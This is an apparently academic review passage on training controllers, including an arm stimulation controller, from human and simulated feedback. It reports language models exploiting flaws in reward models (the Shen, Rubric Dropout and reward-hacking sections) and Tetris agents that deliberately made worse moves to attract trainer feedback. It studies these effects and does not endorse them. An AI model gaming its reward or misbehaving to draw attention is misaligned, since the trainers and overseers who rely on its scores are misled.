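Recent language-model research has tested the effect of varied training tasks when the reward comes once per attempt. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku, and check the finished answer. They trained versions of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 other kinds. All four models did better when trained on more kinds. Since one program can generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from adding kinds of problem, not just more problems.

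Tan and colleagues reduced the number of distinct maths problems used in training, repeating each one more often to keep the total amount of training fixed. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Performance on new maths problems did not fall significantly when the model saw each training problem up to 25 times, but the model overfitted when it saw each one 100 times.

The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues trained and tested on maths, which a moderately small sample was enough to represent, whereas Zeng and colleagues tested on kinds of problem that were absent from training. When Tan and colleagues tested other subjects, they also found little benefit. Performance on coding and science barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

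Experiment 3 is closer to the maths study, since all its reaches came from one workspace. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a controller would cope with gravity, a heavy object or another person's arm. Training on several simulated arms with different weaknesses would be closer to what Zeng and colleagues did.

Two papers from 2026 also support training on more kinds of task, though their comparisons are less well controlled. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds did better on maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two sets differed in source as well as variety, so either could explain the result. *EnvFactory* reports that models got better at using software tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85, with diminishing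 returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller second gain anyway.

Zeng and colleagues also varied difficulty within a single kind of problem. When the problems were too easy, the model mastered them and stopped learning. When the range was very wide, most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful. Introducing harder problems whenever the model got at least 90% of the current hardest ones right worked best overall. A human trainer's scores are wasted in the same way when a reach earns +2 every time, because the controller learns little from it. Replacing mastered reaches with harder ones might therefore help more than adding random reaches.

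### More prompts with a reward learned from people

Adding training tasks can fail to improve performance when a reward model stands in for human judgement. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an original one million, and performance did not improve. Their reward system scored each response against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equally good. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

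They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the prompts, which were harder for the model and less open to this kind of exploitation, and added them to the original million. They also trained on coding and maths first, where answers can be checked more reliably. Together, these changes gave better results than the original prompts alone.

A reward model fitted to a person's judgements of ten reaches would have to predict the scores of all the others, and the controller would be trained on any wrong predictions. Some of the trainer's limited scores would therefore be best used on the kinds of reach that were least common in the model's training data. Direct scoring of every reach avoids these prediction errors, because the person watches each new reach before scoring it.

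## Stability over long training

A controller in daily use would keep learning for months, over far more reaches than the 500 in most of the arm experiments. In Experiment 4 of the 2016 study, Jagodnik and colleagues trained controllers for 4,000 reaches and described their long-term performance as stable. "Stable" can mean at least four things, and a controller can be stable in one sense but not another.

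| What stays stable | How to test it | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, as training continues | Keep training and watch for a fall in success | Ran for 4,000 reaches |
| The moving arm, which returns to the target after a small push | Prove it for a whole range of positions and pushes | Offered no proof |
| Performance, while the body or surroundings change | Tire the muscles or add a weight during training | Used an arm that never changed |
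| The trainer's standard | Have the trainer score the same reaches again later | Used a fixed scoring rule |

The second meaning of stability, used by control engineers, is the most demanding. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable in this sense because it rolls back after any small push. Engineers want a guarantee that a controller has this kind of stability because one that works from 99 starting positions might swing the arm more and more wildly from the hundredth.

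A success rate can't guarantee that. Dwell success requires only 100 ms in the target zone at the end of the reach, so the hand can still be moving. With 30 cm arm segments, the zone is 4.5 cm across, and a hand crossing its centre at 40 cm per second stays inside for about 110 ms. If the two seconds ran out just before the hand left, the reach would count as a success.

### Experiment 4: 4,000 reaches

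Jagodnik and colleagues compared the automated reward alone with the automated reward plus the simulated trainer's final score, making ten runs of each. Every run used the same 50 reaches, averaging 32 cm, and the controller practised each one about 80 times. Results are averaged over the last 100 reaches.

| Measure | Automated reward alone | With the final score added |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell success | 69.6% | 94.0% |
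| Time to settle | 1.19 s | 0.96 s |

Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). Success rates varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 percentage points for the automated reward alone and 2.3 with the final score. No value in a group of ten can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the group's average, so every run with the final score must have ended at about 87% or higher, and every run without it at about 79% or lower.

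The settling times exclude failed reaches. Controllers without the final score failed on about 30% of their reaches, probably including many of the slower ones, so the exclusion should have made their average settling time look better than it was. The controllers with the final score still settled faster.

This is good evidence for the first meaning of stability. Learning and exploration noise stayed on for all 400,000 timesteps, so the networks had plenty of opportunity to drift away from a good policy, and no theorem guaranteed that they wouldn't. However, the researchers tested only the last 100 reaches and did not report a test for a downward trend. A run that collapsed and recovered earlier might not be visible in an average of ten runs.

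Jagodnik and colleagues describe both groups as stable, so the end-of-episode score can't explain why training didn't collapse. The score did raise the success rate, and its advantage grew as training went on. The experiment is also the 2016 study's strongest evidence for adding such a score to the automated reward, although the simulated trainer still gave positive scores to exactly the reaches that counted as successes.

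It is still unknown whether the controllers would remain stable if the arm kept changing during training. The flexors had half their normal strength from the first reach to the last, and no muscle tired. Jagodnik and colleagues acknowledge that the controllers might have learned more slowly or less well if the arm had changed. Thomas's controllers did adapt to a biceps spasm, but that was a single, constant disturbance, unlike the continual changes in a real arm.

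The simulated trainer scored all 4,000 reaches by the same rule. In the 2017 study, people took about an hour to score 500 reaches, so one person would need about eight hours to score 4,000.

### Whether real trainers keep going

The volunteers in the 2017 study had a set number of reaches to score, so the results don't show when they would have chosen to stop. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened when people could stop whenever they liked. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as starting a word game, introducing two users or staying silent, and anyone present could reward or punish it.

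Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions, from 254 users. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, "User M", supplied 594 of the 3,171.

Cobot learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted, even though the average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. User M liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose it 99% of the time for that user. User M and another dedicated trainer gave less feedback as Cobot got better at pleasing them. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or punishing an occasional mistake. They also think that tastes changed, because LambdaMOO users valued novelty and could become irritated by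 something they had once enjoyed. For most users, Cobot received too little feedback to learn any clear preference.

Recording a satisfied trainer's silence as a score of 0 could disrupt training on the arm. Suppose the critic has learned to predict a score of +2, which counted as 40 points in the 2017 study. The first unscored reach then falls about 40 points short of the prediction, even if it was as good as the one before. The actor moves away from whatever exploration noise was present on that reach, which makes a large and essentially random change to the policy.

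After enough unscored reaches, the critic would no longer predict a score, and the controller would again learn only from the automated reward. In Experiment 4, controllers trained on that reward alone ended at about 70%. A controller that had reached 94% might slowly fall towards that level or might keep what it had learned. Stopping the scores after 2,000 reaches would have tested this. Arakawa and colleagues ended feedback early in their maze, but the maze's own reward specified the goal correctly.

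### Displays that keep people training

People may stay longer if they can see what their feedback achieves. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, recruited people online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked over seven days. They analysed 51 trainers in three groups. A control group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent cleared in each game. The third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current state was unlike those that had already received feedback.

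The table compares the two displays with the control group.

| Measure | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 3.2 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| Pieces placed during training | 6.7 times as many | 3.7 times as many |
| Feedback key presses | 2.7 times as many | 4.9 times as many |
| Lines cleared per game after training (control group: 927) | 1,242 | 645 |

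Both displays made people train for longer and give more feedback, though the increase in pieces placed with the uncertainty display was not quite significant (p = 0.076). Neither difference in lines cleared was significant, so it isn't clear that the performance display produced better agents or that the uncertainty display produced worse ones.

The performance group trained for much longer than the control group but gave feedback only about 40% as often, measured in key presses per piece, probably because feedback became less frequent over time. This decline occurred in every group and was slowest with the uncertainty display.

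Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty display distracted people from the game. Any feedback on an unfamiliar state, sensible or not, lowered the uncertainty bar. Later in training, this group gave a lot of feedback on stacks high in the middle and low at the sides, which the researchers thought would not help the agent learn. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) added a simulation of a trainer who tries to lower the bar, and its results supported this explanation.

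For the arm, a chart of recent success would be the safer choice. It might keep a user interested, but it could also encourage them to reward reaches that end in the target zone and pay less attention to whether the movement looks natural.

### Whether misbehaviour attracts attention

A learner could also behave badly when its trainer stops responding. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this in *How humans teach agents* with three groups of people training Tetris agents. In one group, the agent always made the move it expected the trainer to like best. In another, it tended to make worse moves when recent feedback became less frequent. The measure of recent feedback gave each move a fifth of the weight of the one after it, so if a trainer who had responded to every move missed one, the measure fell from 100% to 20%. The third group's agents also tended to make worse moves, but they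 did so when a trainer in the second group gave less feedback, so their own trainers couldn't prevent it by giving more.

Across all the trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The agents that always made their preferred move learned significantly better than those in either misbehaving group.

The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since bad behaviour is hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly. That left 16 people with well-behaved agents and ten in each of the other groups. In this subset, trainers whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than those with well-behaved agents, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1). The selection could also explain it, since people who managed to train a misbehaving agent well may have been unusually persistent from the start.

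Knox and colleagues suggest that an agent could make bad moves on purpose to get more feedback, but this didn't produce better agents in their experiment. The bad moves may have drawn feedback about choices a good player would never consider, or they may have frustrated the trainers. On a stimulated arm, a deliberately bad reach could also spill the user's coffee.

Trainers' standards can change even when they stay attentive. They may become stricter as the controller improves, and may judge a reach partly by comparing it with the ones just before it (see "What simulated trainers can and cannot show").

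### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network can gradually become worse at learning, even with a consistent trainer who never leaves. This problem, called loss of plasticity, is a particular concern in reinforcement learning because the network's training data keep changing. Each improvement in the policy brings the controller into new situations, and the critic's predictions have to change too.

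*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two changes that researchers have linked to the problem. First, the network's weights grow, which makes each update relatively smaller. Adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Second, the curvature of the training objective changes. Curvature is how quickly the objective's slope changes as the weights change. Raising the learning rate again can restore some of the conditions that help a network learn early in training.

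The arm controller's networks could have a related problem because their units use an S-shaped function. Its slope is 0.25 when a unit's input is 0 and about 0.007 when the input is 5. If large weights push the input to 5, the weights feeding that unit change less than 3% as much as they would at 0. Neither arm study reports whether this happened.

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss or consider the causes unknown. *AltNet* (2025) states that nobody has established the precise cause, which also makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory focused on one mechanism, the weakening of the gradients used to update a network. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of random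 variation in a controller's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost. The arm controller uses exploration noise of a fixed size, and this choice might matter over long training.

Real sensors and muscles are noisy, unlike those of the simulated arm. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on three simulated movement tasks, varying the noise in observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training, so shorter training wouldn't necessarily avoid it. In the hardest noisy conditions, unstable TD errors were a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

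Experiment 4 provides little evidence about plasticity. A controller can keep succeeding on 94% of the same 50 reaches after it has lost most of its ability to learn, because those reaches require little further learning. A better test would weaken a different muscle after 4,000 reaches, then compare how quickly the old controller and a new one adapted. The new controller should start with a copy of the old one's policy, so that the two differ only in the condition of their networks.

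A common remedy is resetting, in which the program gives part or all of a network new starting weights and trains it again. Without a backup, a full reset would leave the user with an arm that had lost its ability to reach. *AltNet* describes two ways to avoid this from earlier work. One keeps several networks and resets them one at a time, and the other trains a new network to copy the old policy. The arm studies already used the second technique to copy the PD controller.

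Adding more remedies doesn't necessarily help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets helped less when combined with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range.

### Controllers that exploit a reward model

A controller that learns from a reward model can also get worse at its task as it gets better at maximising the model's reward. Training favours behaviour that the model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation.

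*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a model that fits its data well can still have this problem. The data cover behaviour that people have already judged, while the learner keeps searching for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. A prediction error for rare behaviour hardly affects the fit, but it matters a great deal once the learner finds that behaviour and starts repeating it.

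*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model initially gives a good response to a prompt 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a poor one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's prediction is a weighted sum of true quality (60%) and a misleading feature (40%). If that feature is 1 for the poor response and 0 for the others, the predictions are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the poor response gets the highest reward.

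Training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's predicted reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The values below follow from these assumptions.

| Optimisation | Good response | Poor response | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
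| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces fair responses with good ones, but stronger optimisation replaces the good ones with poor ones. The predicted reward rises throughout, so anyone monitoring only that number would think training was still going well.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models trained to satisfy written grading criteria. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the training score and a more trusted "gold" score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising, eventually to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.

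*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and true reward changes predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also reports declines in performance across several training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete.

However, a flawed reward model causes a decline only if its errors favour behaviour that training can make more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-rated response does no harm.

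In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program used the true reward to make all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Comparisons made later in training could have included those rallies and helped to correct the reward model.

The controllers in Experiment 4 received the simulated trainer's scores directly, without a reward model. But the scoring rule could have had similar flaws, and dwell success would have been a poor way to detect them because it matches the rule so closely. If the controllers had learned to reach the target with awkward movements, their success rate would still have been 94%. Jagodnik and colleagues report that muscle activity was generally smooth and that paths were straighter with the final score, which makes awkward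 movements less likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final version of a language model against human judgements that were not used in training. A user could do something similar with an arm trained on a reward model by scoring 50 new reaches after every 500. At the 2017 study's pace, each check would take six minutes. Over 4,000 reaches, the checks would take 48 minutes in total, while scoring every reach would take eight hours. If scores vary by about one point from reach to reach, comparing two checks would usually reveal a drop of 0.6 points or more in the average.

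A drop could also mean that the user had become stricter. Mixing in some recorded reaches that the user had scored before would help to tell the two apart, because any change in those scores must come from the user.

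## What simulated trainers can and cannot show

Programs supplied the scores in most of the experiments described so far, including all four in the 2016 arm study. Those results are useful to someone with a paralysed arm only if they still hold when a person does the scoring. That depends on which features of human feedback the program imitated, since it can copy the timing without copying the errors or the preferences behind the feedback.

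### Why researchers begin with a program

The most obvious reason to simulate trainers is to save people's time. People would have needed about 80 hours to replace the simulated trainer in the ten runs of Experiment 4, and those runs covered only one condition.

A simulated trainer also stays the same from one run to the next. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) points out that studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because participants get tired and learn as they go. A volunteer who has already scored 500 reaches may judge the next controller differently.

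With simulated trainers, researchers can change one thing at a time. Harnack and colleagues list many ways human teachers vary, including accuracy, availability, knowledge, bias and speed. If one person corrected a robot twice as often as another, the two would probably also differ in several of these ways, and researchers couldn't tell which difference had affected the robot.

Simulation is also safer. A controller learns by trying stimulation that may turn out badly, and a simulated arm that swings 15 cm past its target can't hit anyone. Jagodnik and colleagues describe simulation as a necessary step before experiments on people, to find methods that are effective, efficient and safe.

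*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls evaluations with simulated users "indicative", which seems about right. These evaluations help researchers decide what is worth testing with people.

### From a program's scores to a person's

The 2016 study showed that a program's scores could train the arm controller. To conclude that a person's scores will do so too, and that the person will like the result, we need four premises:

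1. The program's scores caused the improvement.
2. People score reaches much as the program does, or the controller can cope with the differences.
3. People keep giving scores as regularly as the program does.
4. The outcome that counted as success in the simulation is the one people want.

Experiment 4 gives good evidence that the scores caused the improvement, because its two groups of controllers differed in nothing else. It doesn't show whether the scores had to be meaningful. Shuffling the program's scores would help answer that and take no human time.

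People did not score the way the simulated trainer did. In the 2017 study, Jagodnik and colleagues compared the ratio of positive to negative scores in the first and last sessions. The ratio rose in all ten runs with the simulated trainer, but it rose substantially for only three of the ten people and fell for four. The researchers had warned in 2016 that people might not use a similar rule, and had drawn only a tentative conclusion about human scores.

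The controllers trained by people still did nearly as well, so this controller evidently coped with the way those ten people scored. The prediction that human scores would work was right, even though the program imitated a human scorer poorly. That is reassuring for this arm, but another learning method might be less tolerant of scoring errors, and so might this one if people made different errors.

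The assumption that people will score regularly is less reliable outside the laboratory. The volunteers scored every reach because the study asked them to, but most of Cobot's users gave feedback only a few times. Neither arm study tested whether people want what the simulation counted as success (see "Preferences that nobody wrote down" below).

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated trainers can differ from results with people, and that researchers still need to find out which features of human feedback matter. The difference can go in either direction. Jagodnik and colleagues found faster learning with computed rewards than with human ones, but they note that earlier work in another domain found the opposite.

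### Three kinds of simulated trainer

The same experimental result means different things depending on which kind of simulated scorer was used. A perfect scorer always scores by the true goal. A scorer with invented errors also scores by the true goal, except that it gets some answers wrong in ways a researcher has chosen. A fitted scorer uses a model of scores that real people gave.

| Trainer | If the learner succeeds | If the learner fails |
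|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | The method can learn from this type and amount of feedback when every answer is right | The method probably needs more or different feedback, although a person's might be more helpful than the program's |
| Scorer with invented errors | The method can tolerate these errors at this rate | These errors would be a problem if people made them |
| Fitted scorer | The method should work with similar people on a similar task, if the model is accurate | Real trainers may cause the same failure, unless the model misrepresents them |

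The arm's simulated trainer makes no scoring errors. Jagodnik and colleagues called its output "pseudo-human", and it does resemble a person in giving one coarse score after each reach, but they did not fit its scoring rule to human ratings. The simulated observer of Arakawa and colleagues sometimes gave feedback late or not at all, but these errors were invented.

Simulated trainers fitted to real people's scores can help predict problems with live trainers. Knox and Stone used 19 models of people who had trained a simulated car. Far-sighted learners did badly with these models, and later did badly with live trainers on another task. The problem would probably not have shown up in simulations with perfect scores.

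The 2017 arm study collected enough data to build fitted scorers. Its participants gave 5,000 ratings of recorded reaches, in addition to the scores from training. If the researchers kept the movement data, they could model how each person's scores depended on speed, overshoot and the shape of the path. They could check each model on ratings left out of the fit and then use it to train as many controllers as they liked.

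### Perfect answers compared with human ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues directly compared human judgements with those of a program that always chose the clip that had earned more of the task's true reward. On the simulated robot tasks, contractors made 700 comparisons, and the program made 350, 700 or 1,400 in separate runs. Varying the amount of synthetic feedback gives a rough estimate of how useful a human answer is relative to a synthetic one. For example, if learners did as well with 700 human answers as with 350 synthetic ones, a human answer would be about half as useful.

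The program usually did at least as well as people, but on some tasks learners trained by people did better than learners that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may provide a better-shaped reward, meaning one that gives more guidance along the way. For instance, a person might prefer a robot that has nearly stood up to one lying on its back, while both would score the same under a formula that rewards only distance travelled.

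If learners trained by people outperform learners trained on the true reward, that doesn't prove that people added anything. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, was concerned that learners trained on synthetic comparisons sometimes did so too. The program based its comparisons only on the true reward, so the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps a reward model that was easier to learn from than the original formula. Showing that human judgement helped would require learners trained by people to outperform those trained on the program's answers.

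Ibarz, Leike and colleagues made a similar comparison on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their learners first imitated recordings of a human player, then improved using up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. A program compared the clips in most of the experiments, and human contractors compared them in the rest. Learners did worse with the contractors' answers, partly because the contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons.

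That rate is close to what Christiano and colleagues assumed. They allowed for one random answer in ten, which means about 5% would be wrong, since half of random choices between two clips are right by luck. If mistakes explain only part of the gap, it may also matter which comparisons people get wrong. A reward model can average out scattered mistakes, but if everyone misjudges the same kind of clip, more answers will reinforce the error.

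### Invented errors in B-Pref

By 2021, researchers often tested preference-learning methods with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created a benchmark with less reliable simulated teachers. Lee and colleagues would have preferred real people, but testing each new method with people would have been slow, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check the result.

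A B-Pref teacher compares two clips, A and B, as follows:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a minimum, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, it chooses A with a probability that depends on the totals.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε (epsilon).

The probability in step 3 is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R_A − R_B)))

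This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added constant β, which sets how reliably the teacher chooses the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the teacher approaches perfect accuracy. R_A and R_B are the clips' total rewards, with earlier rewards counting for less if the teacher is short-sighted.

Lee and colleagues tested a perfect teacher and five others, each with one change.

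| Teacher | Change | Human behaviour it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Choosing less reliably when clips are similar |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Slips, such as pressing the wrong key |
| Skipping | A minimum total reward | Refusing to choose between two bad clips |
| Equal | A minimum difference in reward | Seeing no real difference |
| Short-sighted | Each earlier timestep counts for 10% less | Remembering mainly the end of a clip |

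The stochastic teacher makes more errors when the two clips' total rewards are close, while the mistaken teacher chooses the worse clip 10% of the time regardless of the difference. The stochastic teacher chooses the worse clip about 48% of the time when the totals differ by 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The short-sighted teacher counts a reward 20 timesteps before the end of a clip at only 12% of its full amount.

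The benchmark used two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer method, PEBBLE, with ten runs per condition. Both methods learned fairly well from correct answers but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped questions or reported ties were more useful than the perfect teacher. Perhaps forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips led the reward model to exaggerate the difference.

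These results reveal a weakness worth checking for with human raters, and they suggest letting those raters say that they see no difference. They don't show how a real rater would affect the same methods, because the researchers chose the error rates and tested each error separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may not match any single simulated teacher, and suggest combining the errors to create more complex teachers.

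B-Pref also shows how a result can depend on the teacher being perfect. With the perfect teacher, asking more questions early or late brought no large gain in most tasks over spreading them evenly. A person who is tired or bored by the end might answer the late questions much worse, which this test could not detect.

Later researchers kept using these teachers. *RIME* (2024) describes the rule for ties: two clips count as equal if their total rewards differ by less than 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. As the learner improves, the teacher therefore counts larger and larger differences as ties. People might instead become fussier once the big mistakes are gone.

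*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) still uses a simulated trainer, a program that compares two possible actions using a reward function hidden from the learner. The program calculates how good each action would be if the learner behaved perfectly afterwards, which a human rater could only guess.

### Contrast effects, measured and then exaggerated

People also judge a performance by comparing it with the one they have just seen. Psychologists call this a contrast effect and have found it in the scoring of Olympic events and student essays. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested whether it also affects how people rate learning programs.

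The researchers ran six experiments with 150 online workers each. Every worker watched two recordings of a program playing a video game and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second recording showed a player of moderate skill. The first showed a beginner, an expert or, in the control group, another moderate player. They took the control group's rating of its first recording as the unbiased rating.

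In all three games, people who had just watched a beginner rated the moderate player higher than the control group did, and people who had just watched an expert rated it lower. Judging by the published test statistics, if we picked one person at random from a beginner or expert group and one from the control group, their ratings would differ in the expected direction 63–69% of the time, counting ties as half. With no contrast effect, this would be 50%.

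Showing the game score did not remove the effect of having watched a beginner, but the effect of having watched an expert was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.07). There was also no significant effect when the rated player was close to expert level.

Ramesh and colleagues then simulated a trainer who becomes harder to please. They trained new players on the true game reward multiplied by a number that started at 1 and fell, either linearly or exponentially, as the player's best score rose. The trainer updated this number at every new high score, every two million timesteps, or once, halfway through training. The table shows the average score at the end of training.

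| Trainer's behaviour | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant standard | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489 |
| One update, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 989 |
| One update, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 122 |
| Every 2 million timesteps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107 |
| Every 2 million timesteps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140 |
| Every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 528 |
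| Every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 240 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 98%, comes from Breakout, where the player scored almost nothing with all three exponential trainers. But in seven of the 24 combinations of game and changing trainer, the player did better than with a constant standard, and with two of those trainers in Beam Rider, it scored more than double. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that more frequent and steeper changes do more harm. The results in the table broadly fit this, with exceptions such as Beam Rider, where the exponential trainer did less damage when it updated more often.

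The ratings established the direction of the bias, but Ramesh and colleagues chose the simulation's curves without fitting them to the ratings. They also modeled contrast by multiplying the rewards, whereas a real trainer might subtract a point, turning a small positive reward into a negative one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, only how strongly each reward affects the networks, so some of the collapse may have come from rewards that were too small to learn from. The same may have happened with the widely spaced rewards in Experiment 2. A simulation fitted to the ratings could show a much smaller drop, or a different kind of failure.

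Contrast effects could also have gone unnoticed in the 2017 arm study. The recorded reaches used to measure participants' consistency presumably came in a fixed order, as the training reaches did. If a clumsy reach always followed an excellent one, a participant might have marked it down by the same amount every time and so appeared perfectly consistent. Playing the recordings in a different order each time would show how much each rating depended on the reach before it.

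### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A simulated trainer with a known goal can teach a controller only the preferences written into its formula. The arm's simulated trainer has no rule about sudden starts, so more runs would not reveal that a user dislikes them when reaching for a hot drink. The researchers would have to suspect that preference already and program it in, so the experiment could not discover it.

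To say that a method "learns human preferences" is to make two claims. The first is that the method can work out a hidden goal from a limited number of judgements. Simulation tests this well, because the researcher can compare what the controller learned with the formula that produced the answers. The second is that people's preferences are steady enough, and the behaviour they watch shows enough of what they care about, for their judgements to convey those preferences, which can only be tested with people.

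Experiments with human participants don't always test whether a controller can learn a person's own preferences either. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and Ibarz and colleagues told theirs to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, so these experiments tested how well people could apply someone else's goal. Both teams then measured success by the task's own reward. If a contractor had preferred a more elegant way of playing, teaching that preference could have lowered the learner's score but not raised it.

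Researchers can measure success exactly only when a formula for the goal exists, and in that case they don't need a person to supply the reward. Christiano and colleagues had no formula for a backflip, so they needed people to supply the reward and could evaluate their robot only by watching it.

Simulation can still help if the people who design the training don't know the simulated user's preference. One researcher could program a simulated user who dislikes high hand speeds, and another could train the arm on that user's scores without knowing the rule. If speeds fell, that would show that one score per reach can convey a preference the designer didn't anticipate. If they didn't fall after 2,500 perfectly consistent scores, a real user with the same preference would probably also struggle to teach it to the arm.

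Researchers could test whether a controller has learned a real person's preferences by asking that person. Each of the ten volunteers in 2017 could have watched pairs of reaches, one by the controller they had trained and one by another volunteer's, and picked the one they preferred without knowing which was which. If the controllers had learned individual preferences, volunteers should pick their own more than half the time. A result close to half would suggest that the controllers had learned only what everyone wanted, such as reaching the target.

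### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of trainer. They have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their judgements may reflect preferences that a researcher never thought to program. But researchers chose the errors in B-Pref, whereas a language model's errors are unplanned and remain unmeasured unless someone compares its answers with people's.

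Much of the recent work uses language models to play the user of an AI assistant, and the choice of model can change the result greatly. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports a test that kept the assistant the same and had four language models each play the user in the same 90 episodes of an environment called CookSim.

| Model playing the user | Success before the deadline | Success at any time | Words from the user per episode |
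|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

The assistant succeeded before the deadline in 2 of 90 episodes with Qwen3.8-27B as the user, and in 26 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who saw only one of these results would judge the assistant very differently from someone who saw only the other. The other three models gave between 19 and 26 successes, a range that chance could easily explain. Qwen3.8-27B also used by far the most words, which might have taken up time, although the success rate with it was the lowest even without the deadline.

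Agreement among three language models doesn't show that any of them behaves like a person, since they may share habits. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, argue that existing tools for simulating users offer few ways to judge the quality of the simulated interactions. Their toolkit adds six measures of the interactions' realism, coverage of an assistant's abilities and effectiveness. A realism measure is a useful filter, but a simulated user could sound natural and still succeed or give up at different points from real users.

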